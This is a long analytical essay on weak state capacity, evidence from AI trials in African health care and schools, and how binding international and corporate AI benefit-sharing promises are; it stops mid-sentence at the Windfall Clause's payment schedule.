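Rwanda and Nigeria both get childhood vaccines through Gavi on similar terms, though Nigeria has to pay a growing share of the cost because its income is higher. In 2022, 98% of Rwandan infants got three doses of the DTP vaccine, allAfrica reported. In Nigeria the figure was 55% that year and 62% in 2025, according to WHO and UNICEF's *Nigeria* (2026). Nigeria also has lower coverage than Uganda for BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine given soon after birth, at 68% compared with 98% in 2025 (WHO and UNICEF, 2026).

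Rwanda and Nigeria differ in many other ways. Nigeria has nearly 20 times as many births a year, spread over 36 states and 774 local governments that share responsibility for clinics with the federal government. Armed groups make parts of the north dangerous for health workers. UN News' *Childhood vaccination rate increases slightly, but millions remain unprotected* (2026) names conflict, poverty and growing hesitancy as the main reasons children worldwide still miss vaccines, and only some of this depends on how competent officials are. Nigeria also ran out of DTP vaccine for a month in 2025, so supply was not quite equal either.

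Rwanda is small and densely settled, which makes it easier to vaccinate children. It has also built an administration that reaches each household. Villagers elect community health workers, who know which families have a newborn, and district mayors sign yearly performance contracts with the president. Political will and state capacity are hard to separate here, because an authoritarian government that cares about a target can also punish officials who miss it. In a 2019–20 household survey, separate from the government's own count, 96% of young children had all the basic vaccines.

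Nigeria's figures show what weak capacity looks like from inside:

| Nigeria, 2025 | Share of infants |
|---|---|
| Three doses of DTP, according to clinic records | 92% |
| Three doses of DTP, according to the government's official figure | 53% |
| Three doses of DTP, WHO and UNICEF estimate | 62% |
| Three doses of hepatitis B vaccine, WHO and UNICEF estimate | 62% |
| Hepatitis B vaccine within a day of birth, WHO and UNICEF estimate | 17% |

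Officials calculate vaccination coverage by dividing the doses in clinic records by their estimate of the number of infants, and Nigeria last held a census in 2006. In 2017 this method implied that 106% of infants had received their third dose. An official relying on this figure would see no problem to fix. WHO and UNICEF give their estimate of Nigeria's coverage the lowest of three confidence grades, and they cut their figure for 2021 from 61% to 50% after a new household survey.

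The last two rows both concern hepatitis B. Children get the three later doses at a clinic, in the five-in-one injection, but the birth dose works only if a health worker gives it within 24 hours, and many Nigerian women give birth at home.

Yet Nigeria has shown that it can run a difficult health programme. In 2012 it had more than half of the world's wild polio cases. The government and its partners set up emergency operations centres, tracked vaccinators by GPS and sent them back to houses they had missed. In 2020 the WHO certified Africa free of wild polio. Outbreaks of a strain derived from the oral vaccine have continued, because it spreads where routine vaccination coverage is low. A government that can concentrate its best people on one urgent task may still be unable to do routine work well.

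### India's toilet campaign

In October 2014 India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, promised to end open defecation within five years. His Clean India campaign (Swachh Bharat) paid poor rural households up to 12,000 rupees each, then about $200, to build a toilet. Officials photographed the new toilets, recorded their locations and uploaded the results to a public website. By October 2019 the government had counted more than 100 million new rural toilets and declared rural India free of open defecation. Surveys from about that time disagree with the declaration and with one another:

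| Source | Period | Finding for rural areas |
|---|---|---|
| The government's online count | October 2019 | Every household has a toilet |
| Survey for the sanitation ministry | 2018–19 | 93% of households have access to a toilet, and nearly all of them use it |
| National Statistical Office | July–December 2018 | 71% of households have access to a toilet |
| Research Institute for Compassionate Economics, four northern states | 2018 | 71% of households own a toilet, and 44% of people defecate in the open |
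| National Family Health Survey | 2019–21 | 26% of households have no toilet they use |

The government objected that families might deny having a toilet in the hope of getting another subsidy, and the statistical office itself warned of this. Such denials may explain part of the gap in access, but they cannot explain the northern survey's result, because its researchers had visited many of the same families in 2014 and asked about each person separately. Open defecation had fallen very quickly, from 70% to 44% of people in four years. But about 23% of people in households with a toilet still went in the open, the same share as before the campaign. Nearly all the progress came from building more toilets, with little change in what owners did. More than half of the people surveyed knew of some coercion in their village, such as fines or threats to withhold food rations.

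Diane Coffey and Dean Spears, who founded the institute, argue in *Where India Goes* (2017) that caste explains much of the reluctance. Indians associate emptying latrine pits with the lowest castes, so higher-caste families want a very large pit that takes decades to fill, or prefer to defecate in the fields. District officers can count pits, but few have any means of changing these attitudes.

The dispute over deaths is harder to settle. In *Toilet construction under the Swachh Bharat Mission and infant mortality in India*, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2024) compared districts over time and found that each rise of 10 percentage points in toilet access was associated with 0.9 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births. They estimate that the campaign prevented 60,000–70,000 infant deaths a year. That total is consistent with the rate they found, since a rise of 30 points across India's roughly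 24 million yearly births would mean about 65,000 fewer deaths.

Districts that built toilets quickly may also have been better at everything else, which weakens the estimate. India was handing out cooking-gas connections and running extra vaccination drives in the same years, and the statistical adjustments can remove only part of their effect. The national trend in infant mortality shows no obvious break. The rate fell 22% between 2009 and 2014, from 50 to 39 per 1,000 births, and 23% between 2014 and 2019, from 39 to 30. Randomised trials of the previous campaign also found little effect on health. In Odisha, a programme raised the share of households with a latrine from 9% to 63% in the villages it reached, but children there had just as much diarrhoea as those elsewhere.

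Defenders can reply that many families in Odisha did not use their latrines, and that Clean India got far more people to change their habits. The programme plausibly saved some lives, because open defecation did fall, but the figure of 60,000 a year rests on an association and is much less certain than the number of toilets.

### Form without function

*Building State Capability* (2017), by the development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, gives a general account of such failures. It borrows the term "isomorphic mimicry" from biology, where a harmless snake may survive because it has the colours of a venomous one. A government can likewise copy the outward form of an institution that works elsewhere, such as an independent anti-corruption agency, without performing its function. Donors reward new laws and agencies because they are visible, which gives officials a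 reason to produce more of them, and an organisation can go on failing for decades while appearing to reform. Asking a weak organisation to do too much too early can also destroy what little capacity it has.

Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster's *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (2008) describes an experiment in Rajasthan, where government nurses were often absent. A charity gave some of them machines that stamped the date and time, and the local health administration promised to dock the pay of those who missed too many days. Attendance rose sharply for about six months. Then the administration began to excuse more and more absences, and within about a year and a half the scheme had no effect.

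Andrews and his co-authors advise governments to start from a problem that local officials themselves want to solve, try small changes and adjust them quickly. Their case rests mostly on examples, with few controlled comparisons. Copying has often succeeded, as when Japan modelled its navy and post office on Britain's in the nineteenth century. Their warning about copying applies when nobody tests the copy against results. According to the World Bank, more than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy by June 2026, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so. The number of strategies is a poor measure of how many ministries can run an AI service.

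### How smallpox vanished from weak states

Smallpox was eradicated even in countries with weak states, so capacity does not decide everything. In 1967, when the WHO began an intensified campaign, the disease was killing one to two million people a year, mostly in poor countries with few clinics. Ethiopia and Bangladesh stopped it despite war or its aftermath, and the last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977. The whole effort cost about $300 million.

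Several features of the campaign reduced what it asked of governments:

| Feature | What it made unnecessary |
|---|---|
| Freeze-dried vaccine that stayed potent for a month at 37°C | Refrigerators in villages |
| A small forked needle that held one dose between its prongs | Skilled vaccinators and about three quarters of the vaccine |
| A scar on the arm of anyone whose vaccination had worked | Written records |
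| Vaccinating the contacts of each patient | Reaching nearly everyone |

In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, did not have enough smallpox vaccine for everybody, so his team used radio contact with missionaries to find outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each patient. Transmission in the region stopped within about six months, although vaccinators had reached fewer than half of its people. India later combined this method with huge house-to-house searches, in which health workers asked about rashes.

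Smallpox was also an unusually easy target. It had no animal host, nearly everyone who caught it had a visible rash, and one dose gave years of protection. Polio lacks two of those advantages, since most infections cause no symptoms and a child needs several doses. A global campaign that began in 1988 has still not eradicated it. Malaria is an even better comparison because the WHO began trying to eradicate it in 1955, in many of the same countries. That campaign depended on teams spraying the insides of houses every few months for years, and the WHO gave it up in 1969.

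Smallpox eradication still required some capacity. The WHO and the American government supplied experienced staff, and some teams in South Asia vaccinated people by force. The tools allowed a small amount of skill to achieve much more, but they left behind no system that could deliver the next vaccine. For AI, the useful question is whether a tool can likewise remove demands on its users.

### Can AI supply the missing experts?

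Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in rich OECD countries. Primary schools in low-income countries have about 40 pupils per teacher, and a government farm adviser in Nigeria may serve 5,000–10,000 farmers. Training enough doctors, teachers and advisers would take decades, whereas an AI model can answer patients, pupils and farmers all at once. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) therefore suggests that developing countries could achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if their governments quickly close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutional quality.

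The objection is mainly that weak states lack good institutions. A ministry needs staff who can choose an AI system, test the seller's claims, keep the system running and notice when it goes wrong. The World Bank observes that governments are prone to deploying AI they cannot govern or sustain, and that this mismatch is worse in lower-income countries.

A second difficulty is that professionals often fail to apply what they know. Jishnu Das and Jeffrey Hammer tested doctors in Delhi on hypothetical patients and then watched them treat real ones. The doctors did much less for real patients than they had shown they knew how to do, especially in public clinics. AI can correct ignorance, but beyond giving reminders, it has less to offer when a tired or badly supervised doctor knows the right question and does not ask it.

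AI may also be of little use without a professional. J-PAL's *AI for social good*, from a research network that specialises in randomised trials, describes a test in which ordinary people tried to identify the illness in written medical scenarios. They got 47% right on their own and 35% with a chatbot, because they gave it incomplete information and it communicated poorly. A nurse knows better what to report, which suggests that AI adds most to staff who are partly trained. That would help countries with many nurses and few doctors, but not villages with neither.

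### Checking clinicians' work in Nairobi

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training. Its first AI assistant gave advice only on request. *How Penda Health Leverages AI to Enhance Clinical Safety* (Thitu, 2025) reports that clinicians seldom asked because doing so interrupted their work. The second version, AI Consult, reads the notes as the officer types and gives a warning if something looks wrong. The change removed a step that users had to get right, as the forked needle did.

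*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors over about 40,000 visits. Penda wrote the paper with staff of OpenAI, which made the model. The gains required Penda to promote the tool actively among its staff. Reviewers judged errors from the written notes, so a tool that improved only the notes would appear to improve care.

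Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then measured patient outcomes in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o. They followed 9,347 patients for 14 days and counted treatment failures, such as a patient returning with the same symptoms or going into hospital.

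| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admissions or deaths | 14 | 17 |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but officers with and without AI worked in different mixes of clinics. At one clinic, 585 patients saw officers without AI and 90 saw officers with it. After adjusting for these differences, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. That range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit, but a modest one is quite possible.

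A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had given clinicians its most serious alert. The panel judged 92% of the tool's advice safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice completely in 20% of the cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel thought their response was justified in only 28%. The tool cost four cents a patient, but most of its advice did not change treatment as the panel thought it should. In the trial, nobody rewarded clinicians for using the tool or checked that they did.

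There are good reasons not to judge medical AI by this result alone. The failure rate was only 2% and Penda already audits its clinicians' work, so there was little room for improvement. The model tested was also well behind today's. Serious mistakes are rare, and Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in deaths or admissions. One Penda clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch a baby's heart defect she would have missed. Two weeks of follow-up could easily miss the benefit of catching such a defect. AI also lowered spending on antibiotics by about 15 cents a patient, more than the model cost, though that cost excludes the computers, software and support it needs.

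Public clinics might gain more than Penda because their care is worse to begin with, or less because many have no electronic records for an AI tool to read. Penda is one well-run private network, so its results can't show which is true.

### Tutors in West Africa

The evidence from schools is more encouraging. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 government-supported secondary schools in Port Loko, a district of Sierra Leone. They randomly chose 24 of 48 mathematics classes to use Google's Gemini model in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs at a tablet or computer, and the model mostly asked guiding questions instead of giving answers. Their teachers planned each lesson and led a discussion at the end. Teachers in both groups of classes had the same day of training.

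Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in the AI classes, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The margin of error is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google equates the gain with 1.2–1.7 years of ordinary progress, but that figure reflects how little pupils learn in an ordinary year as much as the size of the gain. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its plan in advance, and an outside firm wrote and scored the tests without knowing who had used AI. Some pupils dropped out of the measurements, and the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, lists 1,637 pupils at the final test and 1,423 with complete records.

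Two other trials, which the World Bank includes in its review, found similar gains:

| | Sierra Leone | Nigeria | Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mathematics | English | Mathematics |
| Length | 8 weeks | 6 weeks | 8 months |
| When pupils used AI | In place of half their lessons | After school | In addition to lessons |
| Gain, in standard deviations | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

The Sierra Leonean result is the most persuasive of the three, because pupils in Nigeria and Ghana had extra hours of teaching as well as AI. The World Bank finds an average gain of 0.12 across 17 estimates from six studies, including several in the United States. Results also depend on how the AI tool is designed. High-school students in Türkiye who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse after losing access to it than students who had never had it. A version built to protect learning largely avoided this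 harm.

The stronger pupils in Sierra Leone gained the most. By Google's estimates, a pupil who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, and one who started one standard deviation below it gained about 0.06. Nicholas Otis and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp. The adviser had no average effect on revenue and profits, because owners who had been doing well improved by about 15% and those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. Both results fit the objection that AI rewards skills people already have.

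A ministry that wanted to repeat the Sierra Leonean trial nationwide would have to supply the devices, training and supervision that Google and its partner arranged for 24 classes. A Kenyan study by Tessa Bold and colleagues suggests that this could be difficult. It examined a plan to hire extra teachers on short contracts, with the employer chosen at random. Pupils' scores rose where an international charity employed the teachers but not where the government did, although the contracts were identical.

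### Finding the poor without a register

AI can also substitute for missing state records. During the pandemic, Togo wanted to send emergency cash to its poorest people but had no register of them. Researchers trained a model on mobile-phone records and satellite images to predict which phone users were poor, and the government paid those users through their phones. The World Bank reports that this reduced the number of poor people the programme missed by 4–21% compared with choosing recipients by area alone.

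The phone method did much worse in Bangladesh, where the government and the charity GiveDirectly wanted to reach the poorest 21% of about 106,000 households. The phone model found 32% of these poor households, compared with 52% for a survey of what each household owned and 21% for choosing at random. Some poor families had no phone, and others changed numbers often. The survey was expensive because somebody had to visit every home, but fewer than half of households thought the phone method was fair. Togo's use of a rough tool was reasonable because it needed to send money within weeks and could not safely send surveyors, but its example does not justify a government with more time giving up surveys.

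### Seventeen studies

A review that the World Bank cites found that only 17 of 9,762 studies of AI in health care (0.2%) measured an effect on patients or care. All 17 looked at tools for frontline staff in poor settings. Another 40 tested such tools with real patients and providers but did not measure their causal effect. The review dates from March 2026, before the Penda trial came out. The Bank concludes that few tools have been evaluated well enough to justify using them on a large scale.

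Part of the shortage comes from how projects begin. A donor or technology company pays for a small trial, the money ends, and no ministry has budgeted to continue it. Devex's *Why AI for good still isn't scaling* reports an analysis by the charity Evidence Action, which found that success in poorer countries will depend less on new models than on hardware, local data and a route into government. Basic repairs can matter more than a better model. In Mali, fixing reliability problems in a phone app for health workers more than doubled their chance of completing the minimum number of home visits.

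Good evaluation also takes a capable state, but a ministry can make it cheaper. It can introduce a tool in some districts a few months before others, choose the early districts by lottery and compare results using records it already keeps, provided those records are more accurate than Nigeria's vaccination counts. Outside groups can do some of the work. GeekWire's *PATH launches landmark AI study in Africa* reports that PATH, the American health organisation behind the Penda trial, has started a smaller trial of a toll-free telephone hotline in Nigeria. A hotline does not require clinics to have electronic records.

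## Benefit sharing: what has been promised and how binding it is

A hotline or tutoring programme that does well in a trial still needs a funder committed to paying for it afterwards. Governments, AI companies and the UN have made many benefit-sharing promises, some worth billions of dollars. A health minister deciding whether to rely on one would want to know who owes what to whom, when it is due, and who can act if it does not arrive. Gavi's ten-year contracts for pneumococcal vaccine specified all of these terms.

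### Resources, access or proceeds

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, count as benefit sharing any effort to support or speed up other countries' access to AI's economic or wider social gains. They sort such efforts into three forms:

| Form | What a poorer country would get | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Compute, data, skilled people, knowledge of training methods | Power, engineers and money for running costs |
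| Access | An app, an API account or a model's weights | Devices, connections, a model that handles local languages |
| Proceeds | Part of AI companies' profits, or of the tax on them, as cash or through a fund | Something worth buying and a seller willing to supply it |

Money is the most flexible of the three, but it does not help a buyer when other buyers' orders are filled first, as COVAX's members found in early 2021.

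Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for benefit sharing. The first is to speed up economic growth in poorer countries. The second is to give those countries a say in how the technology develops, which the paper calls technological self-determination. The third is geopolitical, since a country that leads in AI may share it to win allies, enforce its export controls or persuade others to accept common safety rules.

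The best form of sharing depends on the motive. A ministry that wants growth should buy AI answers from the cheapest provider, while one that wants self-determination may be right to pay nearly twelve times as much to run an open-weight model on its own server. Motives can also conflict. For example, a government that wins a UN vote by threatening to withdraw AI services serves its geopolitical aims but undermines the recipient's self-determination.

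*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires AI's gains to be shared fairly and safely. The framework combines redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. An American sales drive that brought AI to Kenya faster would count as benefit sharing for Dennis and colleagues, but for Adan and colleagues it would also have to be fair to Kenya. The looser definition is closer to how politicians talk, so it suits a survey of promises, though it doesn't distinguish grants from sales.

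Dennis and colleagues also warn that benefit sharing may be redundant if markets would spread AI just as fast anyway. That is a serious objection to paying for basic chatbots, which reached middle-income countries within months, but a weak one to paying for rural clinics' data or speech recordings in small languages, which few companies have a reason to fund. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk projects of this sort, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development goals, while governments debate the rest.

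### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

The term "benefit sharing" comes from older deals in which one country granted access to something and got a share of the gains in return. For centuries botanists and drug companies collected plants in poorer countries without owing anything. The Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992 recognised each country's right to control its own genetic resources, meaning useful material from plants, animals and microbes. To put that right into practice, the Nagoya Protocol of 2010 requires a company that wants samples to get the country's consent and sign a contract stating the country's share, which may be royalties, joint research or training for local scientists. The United States has joined neither treaty.

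A promised share can be worth little. In 1991, before either treaty, the drug company Merck paid INBio, a research institute in Costa Rica, about $1 million for samples of plants, insects and microbes, and promised royalties on any drug that resulted. No drug reached the market, so INBio received only the advance payment.

Technology has also weakened the countries' position. Scientists can often work from a gene's sequence in a public database without touching the plant, and the Nagoya rules do not clearly cover that. In 2024 governments set up the Cali Fund to collect voluntary payments from companies that profit from such data. The guideline for large companies is 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue.

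Promises to share flu vaccine are more binding. Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the WHO in early 2007, after it learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. It feared it could not get or afford that vaccine in a pandemic. Four years of talks led to the WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011. The framework itself is a non-binding resolution, but a manufacturer that wants samples from the WHO's network of laboratories has to sign a contract. Large vaccine makers have generally promised the WHO about a tenth of their output in the next flu pandemic, part of it free and the rest at an affordable price. The industry also has to pay $28 million a year, about half of what the network cost to run when governments made the deal.

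No flu pandemic has tested these contracts, and an export ban like India's in 2021 could still stop the doses from being shipped abroad. But the contracts do specify an amount, an event that triggers delivery and a party that can complain.

Governments have been trying to extend the bargain to other diseases. The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 as a legally binding treaty. Participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they make in a pandemic, at least half of it free. The details are in an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, which governments have not finished. They cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex.

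Negotiators were due to finish the annex in May 2026 and gave themselves another year. The main dispute is over contracts (Buder 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). More than 80 countries, many of them African, had proposed draft contracts in December 2025. One side wants complete standard contracts in the annex, so that every manufacturer faces the same terms. The other wants only minimum requirements, with the WHO negotiating each contract later. In July the African countries and the European Union each put forward a model. Both include binding contracts, but they differ over where to keep samples and sequence data, and over when a company that uses them takes on obligations.

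Progress since then has been slow. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September negotiators were still working out what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and whether to exclude influenza. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), dated 13 November, still gives May 2027 as the new deadline.

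Indonesia had bargaining power because manufacturers needed its virus. The closest equivalent that poorer countries can offer AI companies is data. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, urged governments to treat training data as a sovereign resource and to claim a fair share of the benefits. This is probably too late for text already on the web, because companies have copied it, much as anyone can download a gene sequence. Governments could bargain over data that companies do not yet have, such as hospital images or recordings of speech in local languages. But countries whose languages have few speakers and whose records are on paper have little to trade, and they need help most.

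### What AI companies have promised

The first principle of OpenAI's 2018 charter, "broadly distributed benefits", commits the company to use for everyone's benefit any influence it gains over artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work). The charter includes no amount, date or named recipient.

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has more money behind its promises. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation held shares worth about $130 billion and committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", which includes technical defences against harm from AI (Digital Watch's *OpenAI Foundation to fund global health and AI safety projects* gives both figures). It set no public deadline for spending the $25 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 the foundation made a nearer-term promise of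 $1 billion for life sciences and for easing AI's effects on jobs, the economy and children's mental health.

The actual grants have been much smaller. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the first wave, in December 2025, gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations, all in the United States. The foundation then added $9.5 million to complete that fund and committed $50 million more for 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) called the first wave a small fraction of the foundation's wealth. It was about 0.03%, and the promised $1 billion would be 0.8%. American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investments a year, which would be $6.5 billion here. That rule may not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, however, and a new charity whose wealth is in one company's shares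 cannot spend billions quickly.

In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the foundation's chair describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits "all of humanity" (Taylor, 2026). Some of its work could help poorer countries without being aimed at them. For example, a researcher in Malawi can use an open health dataset. But the foundation's public commitments reserve nothing for poorer countries, and no government or person could sue to enforce the promise as part of the "humanity" it is meant to benefit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the charity and could object if it spent its assets outside its mission, but they would have little basis to object if it spent them all on health research in America.

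Anthropic's promises are mostly personal pledges by its founders and staff. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. This could become one of the largest donations from AI profits. But the donors choose the causes and the timing, and most of the money may go to American or European charities. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profit against a stated public purpose, which is the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI's business has the same legal form. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue to enforce that duty, so a government ministry in Malawi, for example, could not.

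Google DeepMind's mission is also to ensure that AI benefits everyone. Google has made smaller promises with clearer purposes, committing $120 million in 2024 to AI education and training around the world and $37 million in 2025 to AI research, skills and infrastructure in Africa. Together these come to about 0.04% of Google's annual revenue of roughly $400 billion, but the African money is at least explicitly for poorer countries.

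The most valuable thing AI companies now give people in poorer countries is probably the free version of their chatbots, and no company has promised to keep offering it.

### A $3 billion fund without donors

In the UN's Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, governments called for money to build AI capacity but did not commit anyone to provide it. They asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options". The UN's progress page for that request, *Objective 5.9*, lists the milestone as completed because the Secretary-General submitted his report.

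In that report, the UN (2025) proposed a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1–3 billion, mostly from governments and charities. It would concentrate on countries with almost no AI capacity, most of which are among the poorest, landlocked or small-island states. Over two to four years, it would give a group of these countries a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy. A steering committee that includes donors and recipients would run the fund, and independent experts would assess proposals. The fund would close once it had met its goals.

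The report cited earlier announcements, including a $60 billion African fund and €200 billion of European investment, and warned that in several cases nobody had identified a source for the money. Even if the African fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing.

The proposed funding would be less reliable if contributions were voluntary. One suggestion is for big technology platforms to donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of their transactions. Raising $3 billion at the higher rate would require $6 trillion of transactions. The UN compared the idea with the airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion for Unitaid, a health agency, since 2006. But in France, the main contributor, the charge is a tax that airlines have to collect, whereas a technology company could stop donating at any time. The report also describes the bonds that Gavi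 sells to investors, which work because donors sign legally binding pledges for 10–20 years. Bonds for AI would need donors to sign similar pledges.

UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set the target at $3 billion at India's AI summit in February 2026 and said this was less than 1% of a single technology company's yearly revenue. That is true only of companies with yearly revenue above $300 billion. If the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable shared $3 billion equally, each would get about $33 million.

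In July 2026 Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). By then, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI skills and capacity. The South Centre still called the fund "proposed" that month, and no government or company appears to have publicly pledged money to it. Gavi fell well short of its own target in 2025 despite 25 years of results, so a new fund without a record would struggle to do better. The fund is also about to lose its main advocate, since Guterres is stepping down after ten years in office (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026).

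The other UN effort is a series of meetings. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Its chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the points on which they saw agreement emerging, including that sustained investment and access to technology are essential for closing the gaps between countries, and that countries need to build capacity as well as get access. The list doesn't specify how much money would be provided or who would provide it.

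The next session is in New York in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that including every country gives the process its legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on anything substantial. The United States is wary of the process itself. In September its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

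Regional bodies may move sooner. Whitehead (2026) reports in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have begun to put their AI 10 Billion Initiative into practice, starting with five countries. The two organisations speak of mobilising $1 billion. In development finance, "mobilising" usually includes loans and private investment, so a country may have to repay much of what it gets.

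### Delhi, Shanghai and Washington

The February 2026 summit in New Delhi was the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023, and the first in a poorer country. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. The summit also produced an explicitly voluntary charter for widening access to basic AI resources. Several leading AI companies agreed to publish anonymised findings about how people use their models and to test them in more languages. The language tests could be quite useful, because a ministry choosing a model for a nurse line in Hausa has few published scores to go on. But companies that break these commitments risk only embarrassment.

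China's main project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which its premier proposed in 2025. It was launched in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries (Mills 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). Members of a new organisation normally owe it fees and cooperation, but membership alone does not entitle them to chips or models. China had earlier made a more modest, verifiable promise to hold ten AI training courses, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. Chinese companies' open-weight models have almost certainly done more for poorer countries than the organisation or the courses, but the companies have no duty to keep publishing them.

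The American approach is to sell AI to other countries. Under the export programme of July 2025, groups of companies offer complete packages, from chips and data centres to security and applications, and federal agencies can support the sales with loans, loan guarantees and insurance. The motive is openly geopolitical. Before the programme began, Dennis and colleagues noted that Trump administration officials valued spreading American AI as a way to counter rivals' influence in emerging markets.

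This is the least charitable of the three approaches, but it may give a buyer more certainty than a gift would, because the buyer has a contract and can sue a supplier that does not deliver. But the American government can override the contract with export controls, as it did to Anthropic's customers for 18 days in June. A buyer that borrows must also keep repaying the loan after the chips are outdated.

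### Who could collect

| Promise | Who owes what to whom | When it falls due | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagoya Protocol, 2010 | A company owes the country that supplied a sample its agreed share | As the contract specifies | The country, through the contract and national laws |
| WHO flu framework, 2011 | Vaccine makers owe the WHO about a tenth of their pandemic output, and money every year | The next flu pandemic, and yearly | The WHO, through contracts |
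| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Manufacturers would owe the WHO access to 20% of their output | Not yet in force | Nobody yet |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | OpenAI owes everyone its best efforts | No date | Nobody outside the company |
| OpenAI Foundation, $25 billion | The foundation owes money to projects it will choose | No date | Two attorneys general, for the charity's mission only |
| OpenAI Foundation, $1 billion | The same | Within about a year of March 2026 | The same |
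| Anthropic's co-founders, 80% of their wealth | The founders owe money to causes they will choose | No date | No known means |
| Google, $157 million | Google owes money to training and research programmes, some of them African | Google decides | No known means |
| UN Global Fund for AI | Nobody owes anything yet | – | – |
| Geneva dialogue, 2026 | Nobody owes anything | – | – |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Governments owe one another cooperation | No date | Nobody |
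| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Members owe the organisation support, with no known right to models or chips | Unclear | Unclear |
| American export programme, 2025 | Sellers owe buyers what they paid for | As the contract specifies | The buyer, unless Washington blocks the sale |

Nearly all the enforceable promises are in contracts that companies signed to get a plant, a virus or a payment. The promises about AI's wider gains are offers of gifts to people who have nothing the giver needs.

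A generous founder may voluntarily give more than any treaty would have demanded, and government support is not always binding either. The British and American governments cut their support for Gavi without breaking any contract. But a ministry cannot hire nurses or build a service if it does not know whether or when the money will come, or what it will be for.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies make a binding commitment now to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. Companies would sign before anyone knows which of them will earn such profits, so a company with a small chance of doing so would give up little.

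The amount would depend on a company's profit as a share of gross world product, the total yearly output of every country. As with income tax, each rate would apply only to the slice of profit within its bracket. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so the sample schedule would work like this:

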